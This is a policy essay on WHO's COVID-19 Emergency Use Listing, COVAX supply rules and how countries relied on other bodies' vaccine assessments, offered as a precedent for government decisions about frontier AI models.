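# Emergency reliance on WHO vaccine listings during COVID-19 as a precedent for fast decisions on frontier AI

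## How countries approve vaccines, and why most needed help in 2020

On 15 February 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) added the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine to its Emergency Use Listing, a time-limited list of unlicensed products that states and UN buyers can use as a basis for their own decisions. *Strengthening Vaccine Regulation* (Ostad Ali Dehaghi, Khadem Broojerdi et al., 2025) reports that within 15 days the vaccine had been cleared by 101 of the 145 countries or territories waiting for doses from COVAX, the international facility that bought and distributed COVID-19 vaccines. Most of the 101 had not done a full review of their own. A powerful new AI model may likewise become available in a country before its officials can test it. Under what conditions, if any, could that country's government responsibly act on another body's assessment, as most governments did with vaccines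 in 2021?

### What a regulator does with a dossier

Normally, a vaccine reaches a country's clinics only after the national regulator, the public body that approves medicines and vaccines, has examined it. The regulator works mainly from the dossier, the manufacturer's full file on the vaccine's quality, safety and efficacy. The *Statement for healthcare professionals* (2022), from the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) and WHO, describes this work for doctors and nurses.

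Much of the dossier is about manufacturing. Vaccines are biological products, and a small change in the process can alter the finished vaccine. Reviewers therefore want data from each production site on the vaccine's composition, purity, potency and stability, on every production step, and on the controls that keep batches consistent. Inspectors also check the factories against good manufacturing practice, the international standard for making medicines. This work grows with the number of sites, and by early 2022 the AstraZeneca vaccine involved eight sites making the active substance and twelve making the finished vaccine, according to Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues.

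The clinical part of the file must show that the vaccine prevents disease in people. For COVID-19, ICMRA and WHO describe trials in which at least 10,000 people, and usually 15,000 or more, received the vaccine and a control group did not. Reviewers compare laboratory-confirmed infections in the two groups and examine the adverse events. Many regulators also take advice from an independent committee of scientists and physicians.

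The regulator uses all of this to judge whether a product's expected benefits outweigh its risks for a given population and use. There is no formula for this benefit-risk judgement, so the regulator has to decide how much a remaining uncertainty matters while people are dying of the disease. Public health agencies usually make the separate decision about which groups get the vaccine first.

The regulator's work continues after approval. It may check each batch before release, by testing samples or by reading the summary lot protocol, the manufacturer's record of how it made and tested that batch. It also collects reports of suspected side effects and compares their number with the number expected by chance. If something looks wrong, it can warn doctors, change the product information, stop a batch, restrict the vaccine to some groups or revoke the authorization.

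Safety monitoring is needed because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. ICMRA and WHO put the rate of one serious clotting syndrome at about 2 cases per 100,000 people after a first dose of vaccines of AstraZeneca's type. At that rate, a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people would produce 0.3 cases on average, so a regulator could review the whole dossier without error and still miss the syndrome.

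### Licence, emergency authorization and prequalification

A vaccine that passes a regulator's normal review receives a licence, often called a marketing authorization, which allows general sale and use and requires a complete dossier. An emergency authorization is a national decision to allow an unlicensed product in an emergency, on less evidence than a licence requires. For COVID-19 vaccines, the clearest difference was the length of follow-up. ICMRA and WHO state that regulators generally wanted at least two months after the last dose for an emergency or conditional decision, and longer for full authorization. After an emergency authorization, the manufacturer continued its trials, and the regulator could withdraw its permission if the later results were poor.

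Both of these are legal acts of a state, whereas prequalification is WHO's standard assessment of products that a national regulator has already licensed. WHO set it up for vaccines in 1987 to advise UN buyers such as UNICEF, the UN children's agency. A draft revision of the procedure (WHO 2026) requires that a competent national regulator has granted a marketing authorization and continues to oversee the product. WHO then examines the data and the factories, or relies on the work of a regulator it trusts. It also checks practical matters that the original regulator may have had no reason to consider, such as whether the vaccine will survive a weak cold chain (the refrigerated route from factory to clinic) and whether it fits the immunization schedules of the countries that will receive it.

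Prequalification was poorly suited to a pandemic because it often takes several months and requires a licence, which a brand-new vaccine does not yet have. WHO had not prequalified any COVID-19 vaccines when *COVID-19 vaccines are now approved in some countries* (Anyiam-Osigwe, 2021) explained the system at the start of February 2021. WHO instead used its Emergency Use Listing, which it describes as a risk-benefit assessment of an essential set of data, whereas it describes prequalification as a review of extensive data.

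### Why most countries could not do this alone

A full vaccine review requires toxicologists, statisticians, manufacturing specialists, inspectors and a laboratory, and many states had few of these in 2020. In *Accelerating regulation in response to COVID-19*, Humphreys (2020) quoted WHO regulation expert Samvel Azatyan on an estimate that around a third of national regulators could not perform even core functions such as product assessment.

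WHO has a finer measure. Its Global Benchmarking Tool is a list of 268 sub-indicators that cover functions from trial oversight to batch release, and the result is a maturity level from 1 to 4. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues, most of them WHO staff, gave this distribution in their study of 194 national regulators:

| Maturity level | What it means | Regulators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 111 |
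| 2 | An evolving system that performs essential functions in part | 25 |
| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system | 33 |
| 4 | Advanced performance and continuous improvement | 25 |

Of the 194 countries, 136 (70%) were below level 3, the level WHO sets as its target. Level 3 also matters to manufacturers, because vaccines developed in countries at level 1 or 2 are not eligible for WHO's listing or for prequalification, as Gaspar (2022) explained in *Working together to build effective & efficient regulatory systems*.

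The table's breakdown by level is less certain than its total. Gaspar, who then headed WHO's regulation and prequalification department, showed figures for November 2020 with 100 countries at level 1, 41 at level 2 and 53 at levels 3 and 4 combined. That puts 73% below level 3, a share similar to the table's, though the two counts clearly place some countries at different levels. He also noted that Singapore's regulator became the first in the world to reach level 4 after an assessment, in February 2022, so most of the 25 regulators at level 4 in the study presumably held that grade without being assessed.

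A regulator at level 1 may still be able to do some of its work, because WHO bases the overall grade on a regulator's weakest function. An agency with decent reviewers but no working system of batch release can be graded level 1. This may be why Azatyan's estimate of a third is so much lower than the 57% of regulators at level 1.

Workload was a problem even for better-equipped regulators. A senior manager at South Africa's regulator told Humphreys that the agency had been receiving about 20 applications a month for medical products, but from April 2020 it received about 250 a month, mostly for products to prevent, detect or treat COVID-19. By its own account, the agency was one of the first African regulators to reach level 3 for vaccines, and it did so only in 2022 (SAHPRA, 2026).

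Batch testing shows how specialized vaccine regulation is. Some regulators still took samples for testing after they had authorized a COVID-19 vaccine. In TechNet-21's *Q&A for Session 05* (2021), the presenters of a briefing on vaccine introduction questioned the value of this testing. They said that regulators in the manufacturing countries had already tested and released the batches, and that the receiving regulators probably could not run the most important tests, such as those for potency. WHO advised against retesting but left the decision to each country.

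Many regulators also had no dossier to review because, as Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues report, they never received an application. Manufacturers could not be expected to file in every country at once during an emergency, so even a small country with excellent reviewers would have had this problem.

A vaccine or medicine for poorer countries normally needed approval in the country where it was made, then WHO prequalification, then approval in the country that wanted it. Humphreys puts the average total at four to seven years, counted from the end of the final large trials and the assembly of a dossier.

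Regulators also need rules that allow them to move fast or use another body's work. *Worldwide Assessment of Low- and Middle-Income Countries' Regulatory Preparedness* (Khadem Broojerdi, Alfonso and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten benchmarking items most directly relevant to emergencies in 84 states, 95% of them low- or middle-income. Fifty states (59%) had fully put in place the legal power to fast-track an application. Half had full provision for reliance in their marketing decisions, which means giving significant weight to another body's assessment while remaining responsible for their own decision. Twenty-three states (27%) had complete arrangements for special responses to a public health emergency, and 32 (38%) had them for expert committees on serious adverse events. Ten states had all ten items fully in place, and twenty had none.

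The data date from 2016 to 2020, so they describe the situation just before vaccines arrived or somewhat earlier. In 58 of the 84 states, the regulator scored itself and WHO staff checked the evidence. If the self-scores are wrong, I expect they are too generous.

A state without these rules could still waive its requirements case by case, but Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues warn that doing so weakens the regulator, reduces public trust in it and makes its decisions easier to politicize. Where the law did not provide for reliance, even outside help was hard to use properly.

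### COVAX and its supply rule

COVAX was meant to give countries access to vaccines regardless of their income. Three organizations led it: WHO, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries. UNICEF was the main delivery partner. COVAX pooled demand from many countries, signed purchase agreements for a range of candidate vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and shared out the doses. Gavi's *COVAX Facility Explainer*, written for countries that would pay for their own doses, set out plans to secure two billion doses, enough for a billion people at two doses each. Another 92 economies, most of them low- or lower-middle-income, could get donor support.

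COVAX sent new vaccines to countries with weak regulators, so it needed some check on what it sent, and it relied on other bodies' reviews. Under the original rule in the explainer, a vaccine needed WHO prequalification or, "on an exceptional basis", a licence or authorization from a stringent authority. A stringent authority was a regulator whose decisions WHO and international buyers treated as reliable enough for others to act on. COVAX could also buy a vaccine that had only an emergency authorization or a WHO emergency listing, if the receiving country agreed.

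There was no prequalified vaccine to buy, so the fallback became the normal route. When it listed the AstraZeneca vaccine, WHO (2021) called the emergency listing "a prerequisite for COVAX Facility vaccine supply". Gavi's later rule for supply to the donor-supported economies, in its *Terms & Conditions of the COVAX AMC Facility 2022* (2022), was less strict. It accepted any one of prequalification, a WHO emergency listing, or an emergency or conditional authorization from a stringent authority, and it no longer used the word "exceptional".

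Requiring approval from WHO or another strict regulator could delay vaccine deliveries. Early in the rollout, Health Policy Watch reported that a key holdup was the mismatch between the vaccines COVAX had ordered and those approved so far.

Even after WHO listed a vaccine, supply depended on a formal decision by each receiving country, including the many that could not review the vaccine themselves. The day after the AstraZeneca listing, Gavi (2021) and its partners reminded participants that each still had to authorize the vaccine and sign an agreement to indemnify the manufacturer. Donor-supported economies also needed an approved vaccination plan. The 2022 terms added that these economies should, where national law allowed, approve COVAX vaccines by relying on WHO or stringent regulatory authorities.

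### Terms for the AI question

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. It drops out of the category once stronger models appear. An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before the developer makes it available. Testers might examine whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, how it behaves when it works for hours without supervision, or whether a determined user can get past its refusals.

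## Emergency Use Listing: what WHO decides and what it leaves to states

WHO first created an emergency listing procedure during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016. There was no licensed vaccine or treatment that it could prequalify, so it needed a way to assess unlicensed vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests. According to WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2020), the revised text that replaced the Ebola procedure, WHO received two submissions for Ebola vaccines and listed neither, and no company submitted a treatment. It listed 7 of 25 Ebola tests and, later, 3 of 33 Zika tests.

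Many test applications were poor, with weak validation data or no ethical clearance for the samples. Assessors also lacked international standards and reference samples for checking the tests. Participants at a WHO consultation in Geneva in May 2017 concluded that WHO should fix its criteria in advance, make clear how far it relied on national regulators, and involve the regulators of affected countries. They also wanted WHO to do as much of the work as possible before an emergency began.

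The revised text was dated 8 January 2020, about three weeks before WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency. A later version, dated 13 December 2020, applied to the first COVID-19 listings. It renamed the two expert committees but kept the same basic steps.

The next version, WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022), is dated 9 August 2022. It let manufacturers dispute a decision, with WHO's Director-General making the final ruling. It also added a section on WHO's legal immunities, which the letter signed by manufacturers had already covered. A longer version of that letter now bound a manufacturer's contractors too. WHO kept the eligibility criteria, review times and rules on reliance as they were in January 2020. This version was still on WHO's website in June 2026.

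### Which products qualify

A vaccine has to meet four conditions before WHO will assess it:

1. The disease is serious or immediately life-threatening and could cause an outbreak, epidemic or pandemic. There must also be a good reason to consider an unlicensed product, for example that no licensed one exists.
2. Existing products have not eradicated the disease or prevented outbreaks.
3. The manufacturer follows good manufacturing practice.
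4. The manufacturer promises to finish developing the vaccine and to apply for prequalification once a regulator has licensed it. The remaining trials must already be under way when it applies for the listing.

WHO can make exceptions if the manufacturer justifies them. The fourth condition exists because a listing is meant to be temporary. Without it, a company could sell an unlicensed vaccine under the listing and never complete the trials.

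WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure for vaccines* then requires data showing "a reasonable likelihood", rather than proof, that a qualifying vaccine's quality, safety and effectiveness are acceptable. The benefits must also outweigh the foreseeable risks and uncertainties in the emergency.

The minimum evidence WHO requires is limited. Under both the January 2020 and the August 2022 texts, a manufacturer must provide clinical data on the right dose, on initial safety and on the immune response in the population that will receive the vaccine. It must also provide preliminary efficacy data if it has them. If nobody has such data, WHO may use the immune response as a substitute measure of protection, provided that trials are running to confirm the link.

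For COVID-19, WHO sought vaccines much closer to a licence than its written minimum required. Rodriguez (2021), in a presentation for WHO, described a call for vaccines that were in mid-to-late-stage trials and that their own regulators would approve within six months. The large trials described earlier therefore went well beyond the minimum, and a future listing could rest on much less evidence.

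WHO also relaxed some practical requirements. It does not generally prequalify vaccines that need storage below −20°C, because many countries cannot keep them that cold, but it can list them in an emergency. The first COVID-19 vaccine it listed, Comirnaty from Pfizer and BioNTech, needed storage at −90°C to −60°C. *WHO issues its first emergency use validation for a COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, acknowledged that the vaccine would be harder to use where ultra-cold storage equipment was missing, and WHO was helping countries plan for this.

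### The work WHO wanted to finish in advance

The procedure has three phases: before the emergency, during it and after the listing. Most of the work belongs in the first, when WHO signs information-sharing agreements with regulators of record, the national regulators responsible for overseeing the products that WHO may list. These agreements, which are compulsory for vaccines, allow WHO to use a regulator's assessment of the manufacturing, animal studies, clinical trials and factories.

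WHO also discusses with regulators and ethics committees in at-risk countries what role they will play. It draws up a roster of outside experts, checks them for conflicts of interest and requires them to keep information confidential. The roster can include staff from the regulators of manufacturing countries and of affected countries. In the ideal case, some of these experts assess a vaccine while it is still in development and update their report as new data arrive, so that only a short final decision remains when the emergency comes.

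COVID-19 did not allow this, since the virus was new. As WHO's *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* page explains, work on vaccines started only after WHO had declared the emergency on 30 January 2020. Much of the preparation therefore had to take place during the pandemic:

- WHO had been working to align regulators since February 2020, according to Rodriguez (2020).
- In October it invited manufacturers to apply for a listing or for prequalification, as Anyiam-Osigwe reports.
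- By late November its assessment had begun, with experts from different regions on the team, according to a regulatory update from WHO (2020).
- The advisory group that recommends listings got its terms of reference on 7 December, the date on WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Technical Advisory Group on Emergency Use Listing* (2020).
- WHO listed Comirnaty on 31 December, a step that Reuters' *WHO emergency COVID-19 vaccine listing aims to lift access in poor countries* (2020) covered the same day.

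Eleven months passed between the declaration and the first listing. Manufacturers needed most of that time to develop and test the vaccines, so the interval is a poor measure of how quickly WHO can review a vaccine.

### From application to decision

A manufacturer first sends WHO an application letter, with a copy to the regulator that oversees its vaccine. If the product is ineligible, WHO tries to say so within two weeks. Otherwise, the manufacturer signs an agreement and submits its dossier, marking any section for which it has no data yet. A WHO staff member then checks that the file contains enough to begin a review.

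The dossier then goes to the Product Evaluation Group, a panel of up to ten experts from the roster. They cover manufacturing, factory inspection, animal and clinical studies, safety monitoring and infectious disease. Because a new vaccine may have no official standards of its own, the group first decides which existing guidelines to apply. It reviews the data, sends the manufacturer written questions and judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

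The experts have no direct contact with the manufacturer, so WHO staff relay questions and answers between them. The staff also organize the meetings but take no part in the panel's deliberations or decisions. The panel works by consensus and records any dissent in its report. Meanwhile, WHO inspectors read earlier inspection reports on the factories and visit the sites if they need to.

WHO's initial review usually takes three months, or one month if a complete application arrives during an emergency. The whole procedure can take longer, because the panel may ask several rounds of questions and has to wait for the manufacturer's answers. During COVID-19, WHO also accepted data on a rolling basis so that reviewers could start before the dossier was complete.

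A separate panel, the Technical Advisory Group for Emergency Use Listing, then weighs the findings against the needs of the emergency. It includes an expert on the spread of the disease, a regulatory expert, two members of the evaluation group and at least one person from a regulator in an affected country. WHO may add people to represent the local community's view. The advisory group recommends listing or refusal, and may attach conditions. It usually makes its recommendation within five working days of its meeting, or within three days of receiving any extra information it requested.

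Both panels only advise, and WHO decides. It then publishes a report on its assessment, with commercially sensitive material removed. The policy covers refusals as well as listings, because a state that sees only successful applications cannot tell how demanding the assessor is. WHO may also give its full reports to interested national authorities and UN agencies. For COVID-19, it drew up a confidentiality undertaking in English, French, Russian and Arabic for regulators to sign, and a form for manufacturers to consent to the sharing.

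A listing generally runs for 12 months. WHO reassesses it then, or sooner if new data could change the decision. The procedure allows extensions, and Comirnaty was still on the list more than three years after WHO added it, although Anyiam-Osigwe described 12 months as the maximum.

In the meantime, the manufacturer must continue its trials, report new data and tell WHO about any change to the formula, process or factories that could affect the vaccine. WHO can restrict or revoke the listing if it is not satisfied with how a problem is resolved, and it suspended one COVID-19 vaccine, Covaxin.

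### Abridged and full review

How much checking WHO does itself varies by vaccine. Under an annex to the procedure, the starting point depends on whether a stringent authority has already approved the vaccine for emergency use and agreed to share information, and whether the manufacturer already has a vaccine that WHO has prequalified. The annex is the same in the January 2020 and August 2022 texts.

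| | Manufacturer already has a prequalified vaccine | Manufacturer has none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stringent authority has approved the vaccine for emergency use and shares information with WHO | Abridged review, starting from that authority's reports | Full review |
| No such approval, or no agreement to share information | Abridged review, starting from the manufacturer's application | Full review |

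In a full review, WHO examines the whole application and inspects the manufacturer. In an abridged review, it still reads the company's data but skips the inspection because it has inspected the company before. When a stringent regulatory authority has approved the vaccine, WHO can start from that authority's reports instead. In all three cases, WHO also considers practical matters such as dosage and storage temperature.

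WHO uses another regulator's reports if that regulator's emergency review was good enough, because it is "not the intent of WHO to undertake duplicative work." WHO's *Use of Emergency Use Listing procedure for vaccines against Covid-19* (July 2020), a question-and-answer document, states the same policy for COVID-19 vaccines. WHO would still assess whether a vaccine suited global needs and might re-examine parts of its quality, safety or efficacy case by case.

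As a result, a country that relies on WHO may be at the end of a chain. The regulator of record reads the manufacturer's dossier, WHO reads the regulator's reports, and the country reads WHO's public report or just sees the vaccine on the list. The first regulator may be the only one that has worked through the underlying data. If it missed a flaw in a trial, WHO and every country that acted on the listing could miss it too.

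The chain also affects how much weight a country should give to multiple approvals. Suppose the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approves a vaccine, WHO lists it after an abridged review of the EMA's reports, and thirty governments authorize it because of the listing. A health minister who treated these 32 favourable decisions as independent confirmations would be far too confident, because perhaps only the EMA read the full dossier.

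Still, the arrangement makes sense in an emergency. A large regulator has more reviewers than WHO can call on, and repeating their work would take time while people were dying. WHO's outside experts may also notice a gap in another regulator's report and ask for the data behind it. The arrangement is most dangerous when the countries relying on a WHO listing do not know how many earlier reviews it depends on.

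After WHO lists a vaccine through an abridged review, any later change to the product needs the original regulator's acceptance for emergency use, and WHO must be notified. Countries that rely on the listing therefore depend on that regulator for as long as they use the vaccine.

### AstraZeneca: one vaccine, several listings

On 15 February 2021 WHO listed two versions of the AstraZeneca vaccine, one made by SKBio in South Korea and the other by the Serum Institute of India. The listing was announced by DCVMN (2021), a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries that includes both companies. WHO took less than four weeks to assess the vaccines, just within the one month that the procedure allows for an initial review in an emergency. That figure may not include work WHO did earlier in its rolling review.

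The two companies were making the same vaccine and relied largely on the same clinical evidence. But each had its own factories, and trial results apply only to doses that match those used in the trial. WHO therefore listed each version separately and advised buyers to accept doses only from the manufacturing sites named in the list. It later listed AstraZeneca's own version, with the EMA as regulator of record, on 16 April.

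The Serum Institute had long supplied prequalified vaccines, so in principle its version qualified for an abridged review. WHO could start from the Indian regulator's reports if it counted that regulator as stringent; otherwise it had to read the company's application. The regulator's status mattered for several other vaccines too.

### Nuvaxovid: a listing on the day of European approval

WHO listed Nuvaxovid, the vaccine from the US company Novavax, on 20 December 2021. According to Life Science World's *WHO lists 10th COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use* (2021), a repost of WHO's announcement, the EMA had assessed and approved it earlier the same day.

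Reviewing a vaccine dossier takes longer than an afternoon, so WHO must have followed the data while the EMA was still reviewing them, relied heavily on the EMA's findings, or both. WHO's experts had also very recently reviewed closely related material. Three days earlier, WHO had listed Covovax, a version of the same vaccine for which India's regulator was the regulator of record.

The listing is hard to reconcile with the annex, under which a manufacturer without a prequalified vaccine is supposed to get a full review even if a stringent authority has approved the product. Novavax had never brought a vaccine to market. WHO may have completed the full review beforehand, or it may have applied the annex loosely, since a general note in the procedure allows it to recognize emergency approvals by the EMA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health Canada. The dates are compatible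 with either explanation. They show that a listing can follow a trusted regulator's decision within hours if the preparation is already done.

### The COVID-19 listings

The table below shows the emergency listings and their regulators of record as of 21 May 2024 (WHO, 2024). By then, WHO's own table no longer included the SKBio version of the AstraZeneca vaccine.

| Vaccine | Regulator of record | Listed | Removed |
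| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comirnaty (Pfizer and BioNTech) | EU, US | 31 Dec 2020 | |
| Covishield (AstraZeneca vaccine, Serum Institute) | India | 15 Feb 2021 | 21 Mar 2024 |
| Ad26.COV2.S (Janssen) | EU | 12 Mar 2021 | |
| Vaxzevria (AstraZeneca) | EU | 16 Apr 2021 | 21 Mar 2024 |
| Spikevax (Moderna) | EU, US, South Korea | 30 Apr 2021 | |
| BIBP inactivated vaccine (Sinopharm) | China | 7 May 2021 | |
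| CoronaVac (Sinovac) | China | 1 Jun 2021 | |
| Covaxin (Bharat Biotech) | India | 3 Nov 2021 | 26 Apr 2024 |
| Covovax (Serum Institute) | India | 17 Dec 2021 | |
| Nuvaxovid (Novavax) | EU | 20 Dec 2021 | |
| Convidecia (CanSino) | China | 19 May 2022 | |
| SKYCovione (SK Bioscience) | South Korea | 16 Jun 2023 | 16 May 2024 |
| Corbevax (Biological E) | India | 15 Jan 2024 | |

The EMA was a regulator of record for five of these thirteen vaccines. For the other eight, that role fell to the national regulator of India, China or South Korea. A country that trusted WHO's whole list therefore relied on several national regulators with different track records.

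### What a listing does not do

WHO warns that a listing is neither equivalent to prequalification nor an alternative to it, although the same WHO team runs both. A listing is meant for a time when a community may accept more uncertainty because the disease is killing people. The manufacturer must label a listed vaccine as for emergency use only and plan how to tell recipients about the uncertainties.

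A listing does not permit anyone to use the vaccine. In the letter that manufacturers sign, WHO states that it has no mandate "to issue any approvals, certificates or licenses for medical products." Member states have the "sole prerogative" to use a listing as the basis for a national authorization. They can accept the listing, ask for more data or refuse the vaccine.

WHO does not guarantee that the list is free of errors, that a listed vaccine will keep meeting the requirements, or that its use is legal in any particular country. It also disclaims liability for harm. A vaccine missing from the list has not necessarily failed, because applying is voluntary and some manufacturers never do.

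In practice, a listing had more influence than these disclaimers imply. COVAX's supply rule left poor countries that depended on the facility with little choice among unlisted vaccines, though they could still refuse a listed one.

### How the emergency starts and ends

WHO uses Emergency Use Listing mainly during a public health emergency of international concern. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on how states respond to the spread of disease, define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through international spread and may need a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General declares the emergency after consulting an expert committee. The Director-General can also open the procedure for a lesser emergency if that is in the best interest of public health.

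One office can therefore start the procedure without waiting for every government to agree that there is an emergency. Manufacturers, buyers and regulators then know that WHO is ready to judge products on less evidence than usual, though the declaration does not approve any vaccine.

The Director-General ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023 after determining that the disease was now "an established and ongoing health issue," according to WHO's statement. The procedure allowed WHO to remove vaccines from the list immediately, but WHO kept them on. Drug Topics' *COVID-19 No Longer Constitutes a Public Health Emergency, WHO Says* reported that the end of the emergency should not affect access to products already listed. A sudden removal could have left countries with doses whose authorization depended on a listing that no longer existed.

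WHO stopped taking new applications but still listed SKYCovione in June 2023 and Corbevax in January 2024, presumably because both manufacturers had applied before the cut-off. On 21 May 2024, a year after the emergency ended, nine of the thirteen vaccines in the table were still listed.

WHO said in July 2020 that vaccines would move on to prequalification once regulators had licensed them. Bimervax, from the Spanish company HIPRA, went through prequalification in October 2023 and never needed an emergency listing. Other manufacturers were slow to switch to prequalification, so emergency listings remained in use well after the emergency ended.

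In June 2024, states amended the International Health Regulations through the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body. The amendments took effect for most states in September 2025 and introduced a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency," which the Director-General also declares. Every pandemic emergency is by definition also an emergency of international concern, so the existing trigger for the listing procedure still applies. The amendments also give WHO a clearer duty to help states get vaccines and other health products during an emergency.

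In May 2025 the Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that calls on its parties to strengthen their regulators and prepare legal routes for emergency authorization. The Assembly had to adopt an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits before states could sign the treaty, which needs 60 ratifications to take effect. If it takes effect, more governments should have the legal power to act quickly on a listing, but the treaty gives WHO no authority to make that decision for them.

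## How countries acted on the listing, and how fast

After WHO listed a vaccine, each government still had to give its own permission, and the time this took depended largely on how much of WHO's checking it chose to repeat. Some governments accepted the listing and issued an import permit within days. Many had their regulator make a decision using WHO's assessment. A smaller group reviewed the data themselves, sometimes before WHO had listed any vaccine.

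### Three routes to a national permission

The import permit was the quickest route. A government treated a decision by WHO or a stringent authority as sufficient and let the vaccine in without assessing it, which regulators call recognition. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues found that this typically took one to five days, and that the regulator, the health ministry or the cabinet could give the permission. Hong Kong and Macao, for example, asked only for an import licence application for the Pfizer vaccine, according to *Regulatory agilities impacting review timelines for Pfizer/BioNTech's BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine* (Patel, Macdonald and colleagues, 2023), a study written mostly by people who worked for the vaccine's makers.

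On the reliance route, a regulator used an assessment by WHO or a stringent regulatory authority to issue its own emergency or conditional authorization. This usually took 5 to 30 days.

The slowest route was for a country to review a vaccine itself or jointly with its neighbours. The manufacturer submitted a dossier, and the reviewers had no earlier assessment by WHO or a stringent regulator to rely on. India reviewed its first two vaccines this way. An expert committee considered Covaxin and the Serum Institute's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 1 and 2 January 2021, and the regulator announced its decision on 3 January in the *Press Statement by the Drugs Controller General of India* (Press Information Bureau, 2021). In the European Union, the EMA reviewed vaccines for all member states at once.

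*A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries* (Suphap, Luksameesate et al., 2025) gives the dates for some of these reviews. For the Pfizer vaccine, Britain took 62 days from first submission to authorization, Switzerland 64, Australia 84 and Canada 90.

The legal name of a permission is a poor guide to how much checking a country did. Patel and colleagues mention nine countries in Africa and the Middle East that approved the Pfizer vaccine based solely on the WHO listing, with no local submission or review, which was recognition regardless of what the certificate called it. Some African governments issued only an import permit, even though their regulators had downloaded the full dossier and questioned its assessors.

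### The African regulators' joint sessions

That happened under an arrangement among WHO's regional office for Africa, the African Union, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, and the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, a network of the continent's regulators. Murray Lumpkin, who led work on regulatory systems at the Gates Foundation, described the arrangement at a conference in September 2021, and Pink Sheet's *Regulatory Reliance Behind The Success Of African COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals* (2021) reported his account.

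As soon as WHO listed a vaccine, the forum's secretariat invited all African regulators to a technical session on Zoom, and the great majority took part. WHO's staff and outside experts explained how they had assessed the vaccine, what they had found and why they thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and the regulators could question them. Manufacturers had agreed to let each country download the dossier they had given to WHO, so they did not have to file it dozens of times and every regulator saw the same documents.

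The session ended with a joint recommendation, and each country then made its own decision. Depending on national law, countries issued a full approval, an emergency authorization or an import permit. Lumpkin said the decisions often followed within a day or two of the session, and at most within a week.

By 20 September 2021 African countries had issued 248 authorizations of WHO-listed vaccines. All 54 countries had approved at least one, including some whose regulators had little ability to assess medicines. The Serum Institute's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine had 43 approvals and SKBio's had 37, while Sinopharm's vaccine had 36 and Moderna's had 19. Lumpkin was promoting reliance on WHO listings, but that doesn't easily account for approvals in all 54 countries.

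The joint session also addressed a weakness of relying on WHO's public list, which shows a regulator little beyond the outcome. Regulators who attended could ask about a missing age group or a factory they had doubts about. Lumpkin warned that the reports regulators receive are often too heavily redacted to be useful. He also argued that reliance takes skill, because someone still has to read the assessment with the country's own laws and health system in mind.

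WHO offered similar access outside Africa. ICMRA's *Deep dive report on the review of provisions and procedures* (2021) describes a secure portal where regulators could read dossiers and assessment reports after signing WHO's confidentiality undertaking. Because of the portal, manufacturers did not need to file in most countries. According to Rodriguez's *Fast-tracking of PQ/Emergency use listing (EUL)* (2021), WHO had shared more than 400 reports with over 100 countries, some of them rich, by October 2021.

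### India's rule of April 2021

India, which had a large regulator and a large vaccine industry, began 2021 by insisting on local evidence. In February, Pfizer withdrew its vaccine application because the regulator wanted a safety and immune-response study in India (Das, 2021, *Pfizer drops India vaccine application after regulator seeks local trial*, Reuters). Two months later, infections were rising rapidly and vaccines were in short supply.

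On 13 April 2021, the Indian government changed its policy to allow emergency approval of a foreign vaccine if WHO had listed it or if the US, EU, British or Japanese regulator had authorized it for emergency use (Press Information Bureau, *Centre fast tracks Emergency Approvals for foreign produced COVID-19 Vaccines*, 2021). The manufacturer no longer had to complete a local trial first and could instead run a bridging trial after approval. A bridging trial is a smaller study that checks whether foreign results hold in the local population.

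Two days later the government published the steps, in Press Information Bureau's *Union Health Ministry Issues Regulatory Pathways for foreign produced COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021):

1. The manufacturer applies through its Indian subsidiary or an agent.
2. The regulator decides within three working days of receiving a complete application.
3. It then processes the import licence and the registration of the foreign factory within another three working days.
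4. The national laboratory at Kasauli releases each batch before use.
5. The first 100 recipients are watched for seven days, and the regulator reviews the results before the wider rollout.
6. The manufacturer starts the bridging trial within 30 days of approval, and the regulator reconsiders its permission when the results arrive.

Three working days is too short to review a vaccine dossier, so approval would rest almost entirely on the judgment of the foreign regulator or WHO. This was still reliance rather than recognition, because India made the final decision itself, attached its own conditions and left most of its checking until after approval.

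Some of those checks were weak. Seeing no serious reactions in the first 100 recipients rules out, with 95% confidence, only harms that affect more than about 3% of people. Watching them for a week could reveal a badly made batch or a very common reaction, but almost certainly not a rare clotting disorder. The bridging trial and batch release were more substantial, but India soon relaxed both. Legality Simplified's *CDSCO issues guidance for approval of Covid-19 vaccines for restricted use* summarizes a 1 June notice that let the regulator waive the bridging trial and the requirement to test every batch for well-established vaccines whose batches had been released by a national laboratory in the country of origin.

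### What WHO counted

The broadest evidence on speed comes from Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues. Between February 2021 and March 2022 they gathered data on 194 national regulators from COVAX's tracking system, questionnaires, public documents and contacts at the regulators. Their best-known result concerns the AstraZeneca vaccine, the first that COVAX had ready to distribute. This was the position of the 145 countries and territories that wanted it through COVAX, 15 days after WHO listed it:

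| Position after 15 days | Countries or territories |
| --- | --- |
| Cleared, with only an import permit needed | 28 |
| Cleared by an approval within two to seven days | 63 |
| Cleared in some other way or later (by subtraction) | 10 |
| Not cleared, but relying on at least one expedited pathway | 21 |
| Not cleared, and not relying on any expedited pathway | 23 |

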